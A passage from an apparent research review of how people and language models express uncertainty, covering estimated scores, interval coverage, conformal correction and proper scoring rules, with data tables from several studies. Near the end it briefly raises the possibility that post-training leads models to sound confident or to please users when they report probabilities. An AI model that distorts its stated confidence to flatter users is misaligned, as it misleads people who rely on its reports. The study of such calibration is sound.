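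If a model answers "Bonn" in 90 of 100 separate runs, the 90% is a rate that researchers observed. It describes the model's output at those settings, which is why researchers use such agreement as a measure of confidence. Steyvers and Peters class it as an implicit measure. The model did not estimate this rate, and in each run it had no access to the other 99. To get a frequency judgment, a researcher would have to ask the model how often it would answer "Bonn" in 100 runs, and its estimate could be wrong.

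Natural frequencies are a way of wording a problem, as counts of cases rather than percentages. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, a test detects 90% of cases, and it also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. In natural frequencies, 100 of 10,000 people have the disease and 90 of them test positive, while 990 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive. The probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is then easy to find:

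90 / (90 + 990) = 8.3%

People often neglect a base rate, such as 1%, when a question gives percentages, and they do better when it gives counts. A right answer shows that the respondent can combine the numbers in the question, but it is little evidence of how sure the respondent is of anything else.

### Estimates before and after a task

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people's and chatbots' estimates of their own total scores. In the first two tasks, 502 people forecast American football results over ten weeks, and 106 people picked Oscar winners. Two chatbots, ChatGPT and Google's Bard (later Gemini), did the same tasks. After making their picks, both the people and the chatbots estimated how many would turn out right. On football, ChatGPT's average estimate was 67.1%, close to its actual 66.4%. But its weekly estimates had a standard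 deviation of only 2.2 points, compared with 12.5 for its results, so giving nearly the same estimate each week was enough to make it look well calibrated on average.

In the other three tasks, people and models estimated their scores both beforehand and afterward. In the first, 164 people guessed what 20 rough sketches showed. In the second, 110 people answered 22 trivia questions that were hard to look up. In the third, another 110 people answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as whether the women's basketball team had higher grades than the men's. A short practice round with feedback came first, but the main round gave none. Each model did the sketches 30 times and the other two tasks 100 times. The error columns show the average absolute difference between estimate and score.

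| Task and respondent | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20): people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.47 | 3.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 9.10 | 13.47 |
| Trivia (22): people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 3.51 | 3.72 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 3.39 | 3.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 4.94 | 6.65 |
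| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 2.15 | 1.44 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 2.50 | 2.07 |
| University (30): people | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 4.84 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 6.39 | 6.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 1.57 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 3.98 | 3.64 |

In the table, Haiku's estimates improved on both of its tasks and Sonnet's improved on the trivia. People's estimates did not improve on the trivia, where they ended up expecting fewer right answers than they would have got by tossing a coin. These results only partly support Bittel's claim in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from the researchers' university, that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. The most striking example in favour of the claim is Gemini,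 which recognised about one sketch in 20 and then raised its estimate from 10 to 14.

People lowered their average estimate after all three tasks. This made their estimates more accurate when they had started too high, but not when they had started about right. Sonnet raised its estimate on both of its tasks, which improved accuracy when it had started too low and reduced it when it had started about right. A habit of moving estimates in one direction can therefore look like learning or like a failure to learn, depending on the starting point.

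A better test is whether the people or runs with higher scores also gave higher estimates afterwards. We can calculate this correlation from the means, standard deviations and t-tests that Cash and colleagues report. For the sketches, it was about 0.37 among people and 0.21 across ChatGPT's runs. For the trivia and university questions, it was between about −0.2 and 0.1 for people and for every model. Scores on those two tasks varied no more than they would by chance, so there was probably little for people or models to notice. The evidence that people learn from doing a task and models don't therefore comes mainly from the sketches, which were tested with two models from 2024.

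The respondents also rated each answer, but the main analyses compare the ratings and totals with accuracy, not with each other, so they don't show whether models have the same gap between ratings and totals that Gigerenzer and colleagues found in people.

### What a model can consult afterwards

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of cue that people use to judge their own performance. Some come from the task, such as how obscure the questions are, some from the setting, and others from the experience of answering, such as how quickly a name came to mind. Cash and colleagues suggest that models lack cues from the experience of answering, which would explain why doing the task didn't reliably improve the models' estimates.

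After a task, a model can work from the text of the conversation, which includes the practice feedback, the questions, its own guesses and any ratings it gave. The text does not include how long an answer took, and it may not include the model's reasoning if the software drops that between turns. But when the model processes its earlier answers again, it also recomputes their activations. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 3 showed that such activations can carry a signal about how good an answer is. A model could in principle use those signals to estimate its total score, even though it has no memory of answering.

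The model could also add up its ratings. People seem to do something like this after two questions, and a model can do it after fifty because it can still read all its ratings. If its total matched their sum, the agreement would show only that the model can add. Researchers could test for this by deleting the ratings and asking again. They could also replace the model's answers with another model's. If the estimate stayed the same, it probably came from the questions and not from how this model answered them.

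Some newer evidence suggests that models may have a sense of effort. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had twelve models do tasks in eight domains and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including effort and ability. Confidence was usually not the best predictor of failure. On standard tasks, the AUROC of the best of the seven ratings was higher than that of confidence by an average of 0.10 in commercial models and 0.08 in open ones. Picking the best rating after the fact exaggerates this advantage somewhat, but effort was most often the best predictor, and its ratings were also less overoptimistic.

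These effort ratings need not come from experience of working on the task. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that self-ratings on these qualities were useful even when the models gave them before attempting the task. A model may have learned which kinds of questions take people a lot of effort, and it may also tend to get those questions wrong.

### Natural frequencies in recent models

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether counts help models as they help people. The study gave six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, problems like the disease example in both wordings. Each problem came with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. To see whether a model took the base rate into account, Jhang converted the probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), because the correct answer then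 follows a straight line:

log-odds(disease, given a positive test) = log-odds(base rate) + log(detection rate / false-positive rate)

A respondent who uses the base rate correctly has a slope of 1, and one who ignores it has a slope of 0. In trial runs, the models' direct answers were already so accurate with percentages that there was almost no room for counts to improve them. Jhang therefore dropped the planned tests of wording and reported the results only descriptively. In the main data, the slopes for direct answers were also near 1 and the errors were small.

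This shows that the models could do the calculation, but it doesn't show whether they think in percentages or in counts. An improvement with counts would also have been hard to interpret, because counts remove steps from the arithmetic.

The answer scale made more difference in a follow-up with four models. When Jhang asked for answers from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 100, the average error rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, and it rose with both wordings. A model that had settled on a probability would only have had to rescale it.

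### Several estimates from one judge

People can improve an estimate by making it more than once and taking the average, which psychologists call "the crowd within". Jhang tested a version of this on models by asking for five estimates in a single response, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right. In one example, the model estimated the probability that Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a local birdwatching club. Asked directly, it said 2%. Asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with most of the weight on 1% and 2%, for a weighted average of 1.925%.

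The five-estimate format did not help consistently. Of 45 planned tests on a range of judgment biases, not all of them about that format, 11 confirmed an effect in some direction. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as worth caring about, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b read that an outcome had happened and was then asked how likely it was, its answers were about 10 points further from 100% with five estimates than with one. On the same test, Sonnet 5.5's answers were about 4 points closer to 100% with five estimates.

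Another follow-up with four models separated the request for several estimates from the request for weights. The figures are average errors in percentage points. The framing problems described the same groups by either their success rates or their failure rates.

| What the model had to give | Base-rate problems | Framing problems |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| One estimate after step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 |
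| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for weights added 2.75 points of error on the base-rate problems. When Jhang ignored the weights and averaged the five estimates in those same responses equally, the error changed by only 0.05 points, so the request had changed the estimates themselves. Step-by-step arithmetic worked best on both kinds of problem, as one would expect when the right answer can be calculated.

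Five estimates in one response are not independent samples, because a model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. After writing 0.5% and 1%, it is likely to write something slightly higher. The spread may reflect what a plausible list of estimates looks like rather than how much the model's answer would vary if it were asked afresh each time. A person who makes a second estimate weeks later has had time to forget the first and may think of different evidence.

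Independence matters because averaging removes only the errors that the estimates don't share. If each of n estimates has an error variance of σ², and any two errors correlate at ρ, then:

variance of the average = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If a single estimate is typically off by 10 points, the average of five independent estimates is typically off by 4.5. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the average is typically off by 9.2, so the four extra estimates barely reduce the error.

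Asking a model the same question in five separate contexts keeps its estimates from influencing each other, but every run uses the same weights and prompt. More runs bring the average closer to the model's typical answer, even if that answer is 20 points too high.

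## Interval estimates

To get an interval estimate, a researcher asks for a range that has a set probability, such as 90%, of containing the true value, whereas a confidence rating is the respondent's own probability for a claim the researcher supplies. The share of intervals that contain the true value is called their coverage. Coverage should be about 90% for 90% intervals, but it is usually far lower, both for people and for language models. However, a respondent can give narrow intervals without being overconfident.

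### Intervals from people

According to Moore and Healy, people's 90% intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. Hansson, Juslin and Winman note that even when people are 100% sure of their ranges, often only about 40% of the true values fall inside (*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, 2003).

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people for interval estimates of figures such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, and separated two reasons the intervals contained the true answer too rarely. One is that widths vary at random. Suppose someone's uncertainty follows a bell curve, and their 90% intervals are half as wide as they should be on half the questions and one and a half times as wide on the rest. The narrow intervals contain the answer 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, which averages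 to 79% even though the average width is right. The main cause was that the intervals were generally too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. On a bell curve, a 90% interval shrunk that much contains the answer 49% of the time.

The degree of overconfidence depends on how the researcher asks for the interval. Soll and Klayman found less overconfidence when they asked for each bound separately than when they asked for a range. To get a 90% interval from separate questions, the researcher asks first for a figure that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, then for one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

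People are also less overconfident when they judge an interval than when they produce one. Hansson and colleagues had 20 students give intervals for the populations of 120 countries, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. Another 20 students saw those intervals and rated the probability that each was correct. The judges were overconfident by about 10 points, significantly less than the students who had produced the intervals. When the judges then produced their own intervals for the same countries, they were about as overconfident as the first group. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two more experiments of this kind, in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged intervals.

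As with confidence ratings and estimated totals, at least one of these formats must distort the credences it is meant to reveal.

### How small samples lead to narrow intervals

Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The naïve intuitive statistician*, explain the difference between formats with what they call the naive sampling model. It works in three steps:

1. Someone who doesn't know the population of Burma thinks of a relevant fact, such as that Burma is in Asia. That picks out a reference class, the other Asian countries.
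2. They recall the populations of a few of those countries.
3. They treat the recalled figures as if they represented the whole class. To judge an interval, they report the share of the recalled figures that fall inside it. To produce one, they read its limits off the recalled figures, so that a 100% interval runs from the lowest to the highest.

The share is a nearly unbiased estimate even when the sample is tiny, but the limits are not. Suppose someone recalls n countries, and Burma is in effect one more random draw from the same class. Burma is then equally likely to take any place when all n + 1 countries are ranked by population. It falls outside the interval if it is the smallest or the largest, so:

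coverage of a 100% interval = (n − 1) / (n + 1)

Coverage is 50% when a person recalls three countries, and Hansson and colleagues found the same when they simulated the process on 188 real countries. The person would have to recall 19 countries to reach 90%.

Two errors affect intervals at lower confidence levels. A small sample tends to be less spread out than the class it came from, and its center may also be too high or too low. A 50% interval based on four recalled figures covers only 39% of the class because of the first error, and 34% with both.

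The simulation predicted almost no overconfidence in the judges, but they showed about 10 points of it. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the judges and producers may have recalled some of the same countries. If a judge recalled exactly the countries that the producer had used, the judge would be no less overconfident than the producer.

Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found further support for sampling in four experiments on single-number estimates. People sometimes guessed values even though direct questions showed they clearly knew those values were the least likely. A small sample drawn at the moment of answering explained the results better than a stored picture of the whole distribution did. An interval may therefore reflect what came to mind and leave out much of what the person believes.

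*The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, supports a different explanation. One commenter on the essay argues that people give ranges narrower than their actual 90% intervals because narrower ranges tend to be more useful in everyday life. If so, a person's credences may be well calibrated even though the interval they give doesn't reflect them.

### Powers of ten

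Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested models on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough size rather than an exact figure. One example is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, for which the accepted answer is 10¹³. Their benchmark, FermiEval, has 1,000 such questions from a school science competition, half of them used for testing. Small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave lower and upper limits for each answer as whole-number powers of ten.

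On average, their 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. This rate barely changed as the requested confidence level rose from 90% to 99.8%. Whole-number limits would hide small changes in width, but on a bell curve a 99% interval should be more than one and a half times as wide as a 90% interval.

Coverage alone rewards absurdly wide intervals, so Epstein and colleagues also used the Winkler score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval. Lower is better. For limits L and U, and with α equal to 1 minus the requested level:

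score = (U − L) + (2 / α) × distance from the truth to the nearest limit

The distance is zero if the truth lies inside the interval. At the 90% level, α is 0.10, so each unit of distance adds 2/α = 20 points to the score. If the truth is 7, the interval from 2 to 5 scores 3 + 20 × 2 = 43, and the interval from 1 to 8 scores 7. If the truth is 4, both intervals contain it, and the narrower one has the better (lower) score, 3 compared with 7.

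Forecasters get the best expected Winkler score by giving their real 90% interval. Raising the upper limit slightly always adds that amount to the penalty, but removes 20 times as much whenever the truth lies above the limit. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty until the chance that the truth lies above the limit falls to 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, which leaves 5% on each side. This makes the Winkler score a proper scoring rule, but the prompt did not mention it to the models whose answers were graded with it, so the score gave them no reason to be honest.

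Epstein and colleagues also built intervals from token probabilities. They asked GPT-4o mini for a single whole number, collected the 20 most likely first tokens, and turned their probabilities into a distribution over powers of ten. They then added powers to a set, from most to least likely, until their total probability passed the requested level. The interval ran from the lowest power in the set to the highest.

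| Requested level | Coverage, written interval | Coverage, token probabilities | Winkler score, written | Winkler score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

The token probabilities spread over a wider range than the interval the model wrote, which suggests that the written interval leaves out some of the model's uncertainty. But at the 90% level, the extra width worsened the Winkler score more than the extra coverage improved it. The paper also describes tuning the spread of the token distribution on questions with known answers, but elsewhere says the method needs no such data. If the reported coverage was measured after that tuning, some of the improvement came from the researchers' knowledge of the answers.

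The scores also imply that the average miss was off by about three powers of ten. At the 99% level, each unit of distance between the interval and the true answer adds 200 points, and the score was 237.6 with 36% misses. A model can be that far off if it misreads the question. A respondent asked for 99% confidence should allow for that possibility, but failing to do so is a different fault from being slightly too sure of an estimate.

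*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) shows that probes can estimate the spread of a model's numerical answers from its activations, without the model generating any numbers. For two Llama models, the resulting 90% intervals covered between 90% and 92% of the model's own answers. Because the intervals predict those answers rather than the true value, they show what the model would say on repeated runs, but not whether it believes what it says.

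### Population statistics and forecasts

Larger and newer models have the same problem. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The team calculated the true figures from datasets on personality, health and jobs. Depending on the model and its reasoning setting, the 95% intervals contained the true figure only 9% to 44% of the time.

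Larger models had higher coverage, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But Opus's estimates were also much more accurate, with a median error of about 23%, compared with about 90% for Haiku. If two models gave intervals of the same relative width, the one with more accurate estimates would cover more true values. Higher coverage is therefore weak evidence that a larger model represents its own uncertainty better.

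More reasoning made intervals wider relative to the estimates, but did not significantly change coverage across the models as a group. Some intervals were in the wrong place. On the US health questions, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true figure was 40%. The models may have interpreted other questions differently from the researchers. One published example was the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness". The question gave no cut-off, and a sensible interval for one cut-off could miss badly for another.

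In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) found much higher coverage on 1,000 questions about news events, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. Eleven models could search older news articles before giving a 90% interval. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More reasoning helped some models here. When models received background information instead of a search tool, coverage for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, though GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Perhaps extra reasoning helps more when the prompt contains evidence.

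Both studies tested Opus 4.5. Its 95% intervals for population statistics contained the true value 43% of the time, and its 90% intervals for news events did so up to 73% of the time. A single figure for one model's overprecision would therefore be misleading.

Qin and Andriushchenko also report that models gave wider intervals where their estimates were further off, as one would hope from a respondent with some sense of its own uncertainty. However, they divided both the width and the error by the true value. When the true value is small, both ratios become large, so some of the correlation would appear even if the widths were unrelated to the errors.

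In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave newer models invented datasets and had them estimate causes and effects by writing and running code. Some of the answers had to be intervals. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score and passed 96% of the pass-or-fail questions. But GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and two other models did slightly better on a numerical score that combines errors in single-number answers with penalties for poor intervals, though the differences were small compared with how much Astra's score varied between runs. The combined score also doesn't show how often any model's intervals contained the true value.

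These intervals are harder to interpret as beliefs, because the models calculated them from data. The benchmark replaces some variables with noisy measurements, and a standard formula that ignores the noise will give too narrow a range. A human analyst who copied that range from a statistics package would have made a mistake, but might privately doubt the result.

### A slice, a sample or a habit

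Epstein and colleagues explain the flat coverage with what they call a perception tunnel. On this hypothesis, the model has inferred a full distribution for the answer, but on each run it works with only a slice of it. The slice contains a fixed share β of the total probability, and its position is random. The model then gives the correct interval for that slice. If the full distribution is well calibrated, this predicts:

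coverage = β × requested level

With β at 0.65, coverage should be 59% at the 90% level, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%. GPT-4o mini's coverage is close to this, at 63%, 59% and 64%.

The naive sampling model predicts almost the same curve. If the values in the reference class are evenly spread, and the respondent recalls n of them and interpolates between them, average coverage is:

coverage = (n − 1) / (n + 1) × requested level

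With five recalled values, the first factor is 0.67, so FermiEval's coverage figures can't distinguish a model that draws on 65% of its distribution from one that relies on about five examples.

It would help to have one run of a model produce 99% intervals and a separate run estimate the probability that each contains the truth. If each run draws a fresh sample of examples, these estimates should be about right on average. If each run instead uses a random slice with β at 0.65, the two slices will overlap heavily, and the average estimate should be about 82% for intervals that contain the truth 64% of the time. In the lifespan task, the model gives a probability for a fixed interval, but the questions were different, so the task can't provide this comparison.

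Researchers could also have the language model list comparable cases before it gives an interval. If the naive sampling model is right, coverage should improve as the list grows. Under the tunnel hypothesis, the list plays no role. Short-term memory limits how many examples people can use, but a language model can write down forty Asian countries and consult them all, so if it still used a small sample, there would have to be another reason.

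A model may commit itself to a single line of reasoning, an idea called the tunnel hypothesis. Epstein and colleagues point out that a chain of reasoning, once written, narrows the range of answers the model is likely to give. Another run might start from different assumptions and reach a different answer. Epstein and colleagues prove that if the hypothesis is right, researchers can recover the full distribution's 90% interval from many runs by taking the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper limits. This works whatever share of the distribution each run covers, but only if the limits vary a good deal from run to run.

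A less flattering explanation is that the requested level doesn't affect the model's answer, and the model writes the kind of range that people usually write. *QuantSightBench* reports that GPT-5.1, when asked for Montreal's population in 2027, answered "~4.52M to ~4.96M" although no one had requested an interval. If ranges like this contain the truth about 65% of the time, coverage will stay near 65% whether the requested level is 90% or 99%.

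That explanation is at most partly right for newer models. When Qin and Andriushchenko left the confidence level out of the prompt, the intervals contained the true value 68% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Asking for 90% intervals raised coverage to 75% and 74%, about a third of the way to the target. Three other models, tested separately at 80%, 90% and 95%, also widened their intervals as the requested level rose, but not by enough. The models may start from a conventional range and adjust it too little.

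Asking for 50% intervals would be an easy way to separate these explanations. A model that always writes the same range would still contain the true answer about 65% of the time, which is too often for a 50% interval. The tunnel hypothesis, with β at 0.65, predicts about 33% coverage, and naive sampling predicts a similar figure. The lowest level FermiEval tested was 90%, where all three explanations predict low coverage. The discussion of the LessWrong essay mentions unpublished findings that people make 20% intervals too wide, which would be evidence against naive sampling as a full explanation of people's intervals too.

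### Repairing the coverage

Researchers can use conformal prediction to correct narrow intervals without knowing why they are narrow. The method uses a set of questions with known answers. For each question, Epstein and colleagues calculate how far the true answer lies outside the model's interval, with a negative number if it lies inside. They sort these distances from smallest to largest and pick one based on the share of intervals that should contain the truth. With 500 questions and a 90% target, it would be the 451st. If that distance is 2, they extend every new interval by 2 at both ends.

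This works because a new question of the same kind is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no worse than the chosen one. The guarantee is an average over questions of that kind, so coverage can be lower than 90% on hard questions or on a different kind of question.

In FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the requested levels and cut the average Winkler score at the 99% level by 59%. Hobor and colleagues used a version that scales each interval by its own width, and coverage came close to 95% in most cases. They say the intervals had to grow two to five times, but by their formula the new interval extends two to five old widths on each side of the estimate, which makes it four to ten times as wide.

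As with the Qwen models' recalibrated labels, the improvement comes from the researchers' record of the model's errors, so it isn't evidence of what the model believed. A one-line program that prints "3 to 5" after every Fermi question would also reach 90% coverage after correction, though its corrected intervals would be very wide.

The width needed after correction is more informative. If a model's corrected intervals are much narrower than the program's, its original answers contained information about the true values. The narrower intervals could come entirely from better estimates. To test this, a researcher could keep each estimate but shuffle the original widths among the questions before applying the scaled correction. If the intervals then had to be wider on average to reach the same coverage, the model's original widths carried some information about which estimates were likely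 to be wrong.

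## Proper scoring rules and incentives

Researchers often pay people according to a proper scoring rule, which gives an honest report the best expected score. The mathematics is the same for a language model, but the rule encourages honesty only if the respondent wants a good score, and a model may not want anything.

### Why honesty gets the best expected score

Suppose someone has a credence p that the Nile is longer than 7,000 km, and reports the probability r. Under the Brier score, they lose (1 − r)² if it is longer and r² if it isn't. From their own point of view:

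expected loss = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

Multiplying this out and regrouping the terms gives:

expected loss = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The report affects only the second term, which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. Someone with a credence of 0.7 therefore expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7 and 0.30 by reporting 1.

The logarithmic rule is also proper. Its loss is −ln r if the statement is true and −ln(1 − r) if it is false. Absolute error, the distance between the report and the outcome, is not proper, though it looks just as reasonable. The table gives the expected loss under each rule for someone with a credence of 0.7.

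| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, the best report is 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

Statisticians have known since the 1950s how to construct every proper rule for a finite set of outcomes. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Leonard Savage made such rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a report they published as a journal article in 2007, put Savage's construction on a rigorous footing. For a yes-or-no question, take any curve G that bends upwards everywhere, write G′ for its slope, and set:

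score if yes = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

score if no = G(r) − rG′(r)

Someone with credence p then expects a score of G(r) + (p − r)G′(r), which is the height at p of the tangent to the curve at r. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at r, so the respondent expects the highest score by reporting r = p. Setting G(r) = −r(1 − r) gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better.

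To get from this result to an honest report, researchers need five assumptions about the respondent:

- It has a credence.
- It wants the score, or the money that depends on it.
- It is neutral to risk, so only the average payoff matters.
- It understands the rule well enough to see which report is best.
- It has no outside stake in the report or the outcome. A consultant who would lose a client by saying "maybe" has one.

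### Whether incentives work on people

Risk aversion is the best-known problem. Suppose a person is 90% sure that an event will happen and is paid $100 × (1 − Brier loss). An honest report pays $99 if the event happens and $19 if it doesn't. A report of 83% pays about $97 or $31. The honest report has the higher average, $91.00 compared with $90.51, but a cautious person may give up $2 in the likely case for another $12 in the unlikely one. If they value money by its square root, so that four times the money is only twice as good, 83% is their best report. A researcher who took that report at face value would underestimate their confidence.

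*A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, by Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, points out that traditional proper scoring rules work only for people who maximise their average payoff. The paper's solution is to have people report probabilities they already know, measure how each person distorts them, and use this to correct that person's other reports. *Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley, 2015) develops a method for people who weigh losses more heavily than gains.

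Another remedy is to pay in chances of winning a prize. As Sandroni and Shmaya describe it, there are two possible payments, and the chance of receiving the larger one depends on a proper score. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013), respondents receive the larger payment if their loss is smaller than a random number. If that number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a respondent with a Brier loss of 0.04 receives it 96% of the time. With only two possible payments, anyone who prefers the larger one wants the highest chance of getting it, however they feel about risk.

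Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this scheme on a belief they knew in advance. They told students the chance that a random draw had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report it. When the chance was 8 in 10, a report of 80% won an $8 prize 96% of the time if the urn was red and 36% if it was blue. That is 84% overall, and no other report gave a higher chance of winning. They told every group that honest reporting gave the best chance of winning, but varied how much they told each group about the payoffs.

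| What participants saw | False reports | False reports when the known chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Full payoff details | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Full details and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No payoff figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

People who saw the details tended to move their reports towards 50%, even though the lottery removed the theoretical reason for cautious people to hedge. The payoffs make this tempting. Someone who knows there is an 80% chance that the urn is red and reports 70% lowers their overall chance of winning by only one point, to 83%, but raises their chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. Some participants explained that a report of 50% would win 75% of the time whatever happened. Participants' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported.

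Another group started without payoff figures but saw after each round what their reports had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. The distortion can also change a study's conclusions. When Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women when participants saw no payoff details, but the gap disappeared when they saw them.

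Incentives can still help. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. *Replication* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2020) largely repeated Hossain and Okui's comparison of the lottery scheme with direct payment by a quadratic score, and found similar results. There is less evidence of a benefit online. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) gave respondents known probabilities to report and found no difference in average accuracy between two incentive schemes and a flat fee. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon) found that such schemes required significantly more mental effort than simply asking.

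Participants who saw no payoff figures also had a prize at stake, but they had to take the researchers' word that honesty paid. They reported the most honestly, which is awkward for a method whose appeal is that it doesn't depend on trust.

### Grading a model's forecasts

Researchers grade language models' forecasts with scoring rules, describe the rules in prompts, and use them as rewards in training. Only training changes the models' parameters.

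A proper scoring rule can grade respondents that don't want a good score or know they are being scored. Under such a rule, no forecaster can expect to beat one who states the true probabilities, so the score is a fair grade for any source of forecasts. Researchers can lose this property when they summarise the scores. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which rescale a forecaster's average score against that of a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

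By this standard, machines now forecast about as well as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, their lead was 20 points. Individually, four of the professionals outscored every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents were also statistically level with skilled human forecasters on another benchmark, ForecastBench, by July 2026.

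These results are about accuracy. Gneiting and Raftery mention a much simpler forecaster, the historical record of 4 July temperatures in Seattle, which produces calibrated forecasts for the next 4 July but has no beliefs about the weather. The Metaculus bots do something far harder and plausibly represent the situations they forecast, but we can't determine from a score whether a submitted probability was the model's credence or the result of a good procedure for producing probabilities. The team's forecast is even less likely to be a credence, since it combines the work of ten bots.

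### Describing a score in a prompt

A researcher who tells a model that it will be scored by squared error is trying to do what Danz and colleagues did with the $8 prize. It is still unclear whether the model has a credence, and the other assumptions behind scoring rules are doubtful too. A student who wins keeps the money, but a model's parameters are the same after the conversation whatever it scored. If the model has no preference for a better score, its attitude to risk can't distort its report, but the scoring rule also gives it no incentive to report truthfully. A capable model can probably derive the best report under the Brier rule, which most people can't, but it may not use the derivation when it writes a number. If post-training has taught it to sound confident or to please the user, it may also have something like an outside stake in what it reports.

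In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore avoid assuming that a model has any particular preferences. They remark that it is hard to make an incentive credible to a model in a simulation, but they did test what happens when a prompt mentions a score. Four model configurations estimated the probability of a diagnosis in four medical tasks, such as whether a patient had structural heart disease, given their age and heart readings. Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers ran each model on every case five times.

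The standard prompt asked only for the probability. A second prompt told the model that its answer would be scored by squared error, and a third by absolute error. A fourth mentioned no score but told the model to use Bayesian reasoning, starting from how common the condition is. The table shows how many percentage points the reports typically moved from those under the standard prompt. Its first column shows how much the answers varied when the standard prompt was repeated.

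| Model | Repeating the standard prompt | Squared error | Absolute error | Bayesian reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 20.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 26.6 |

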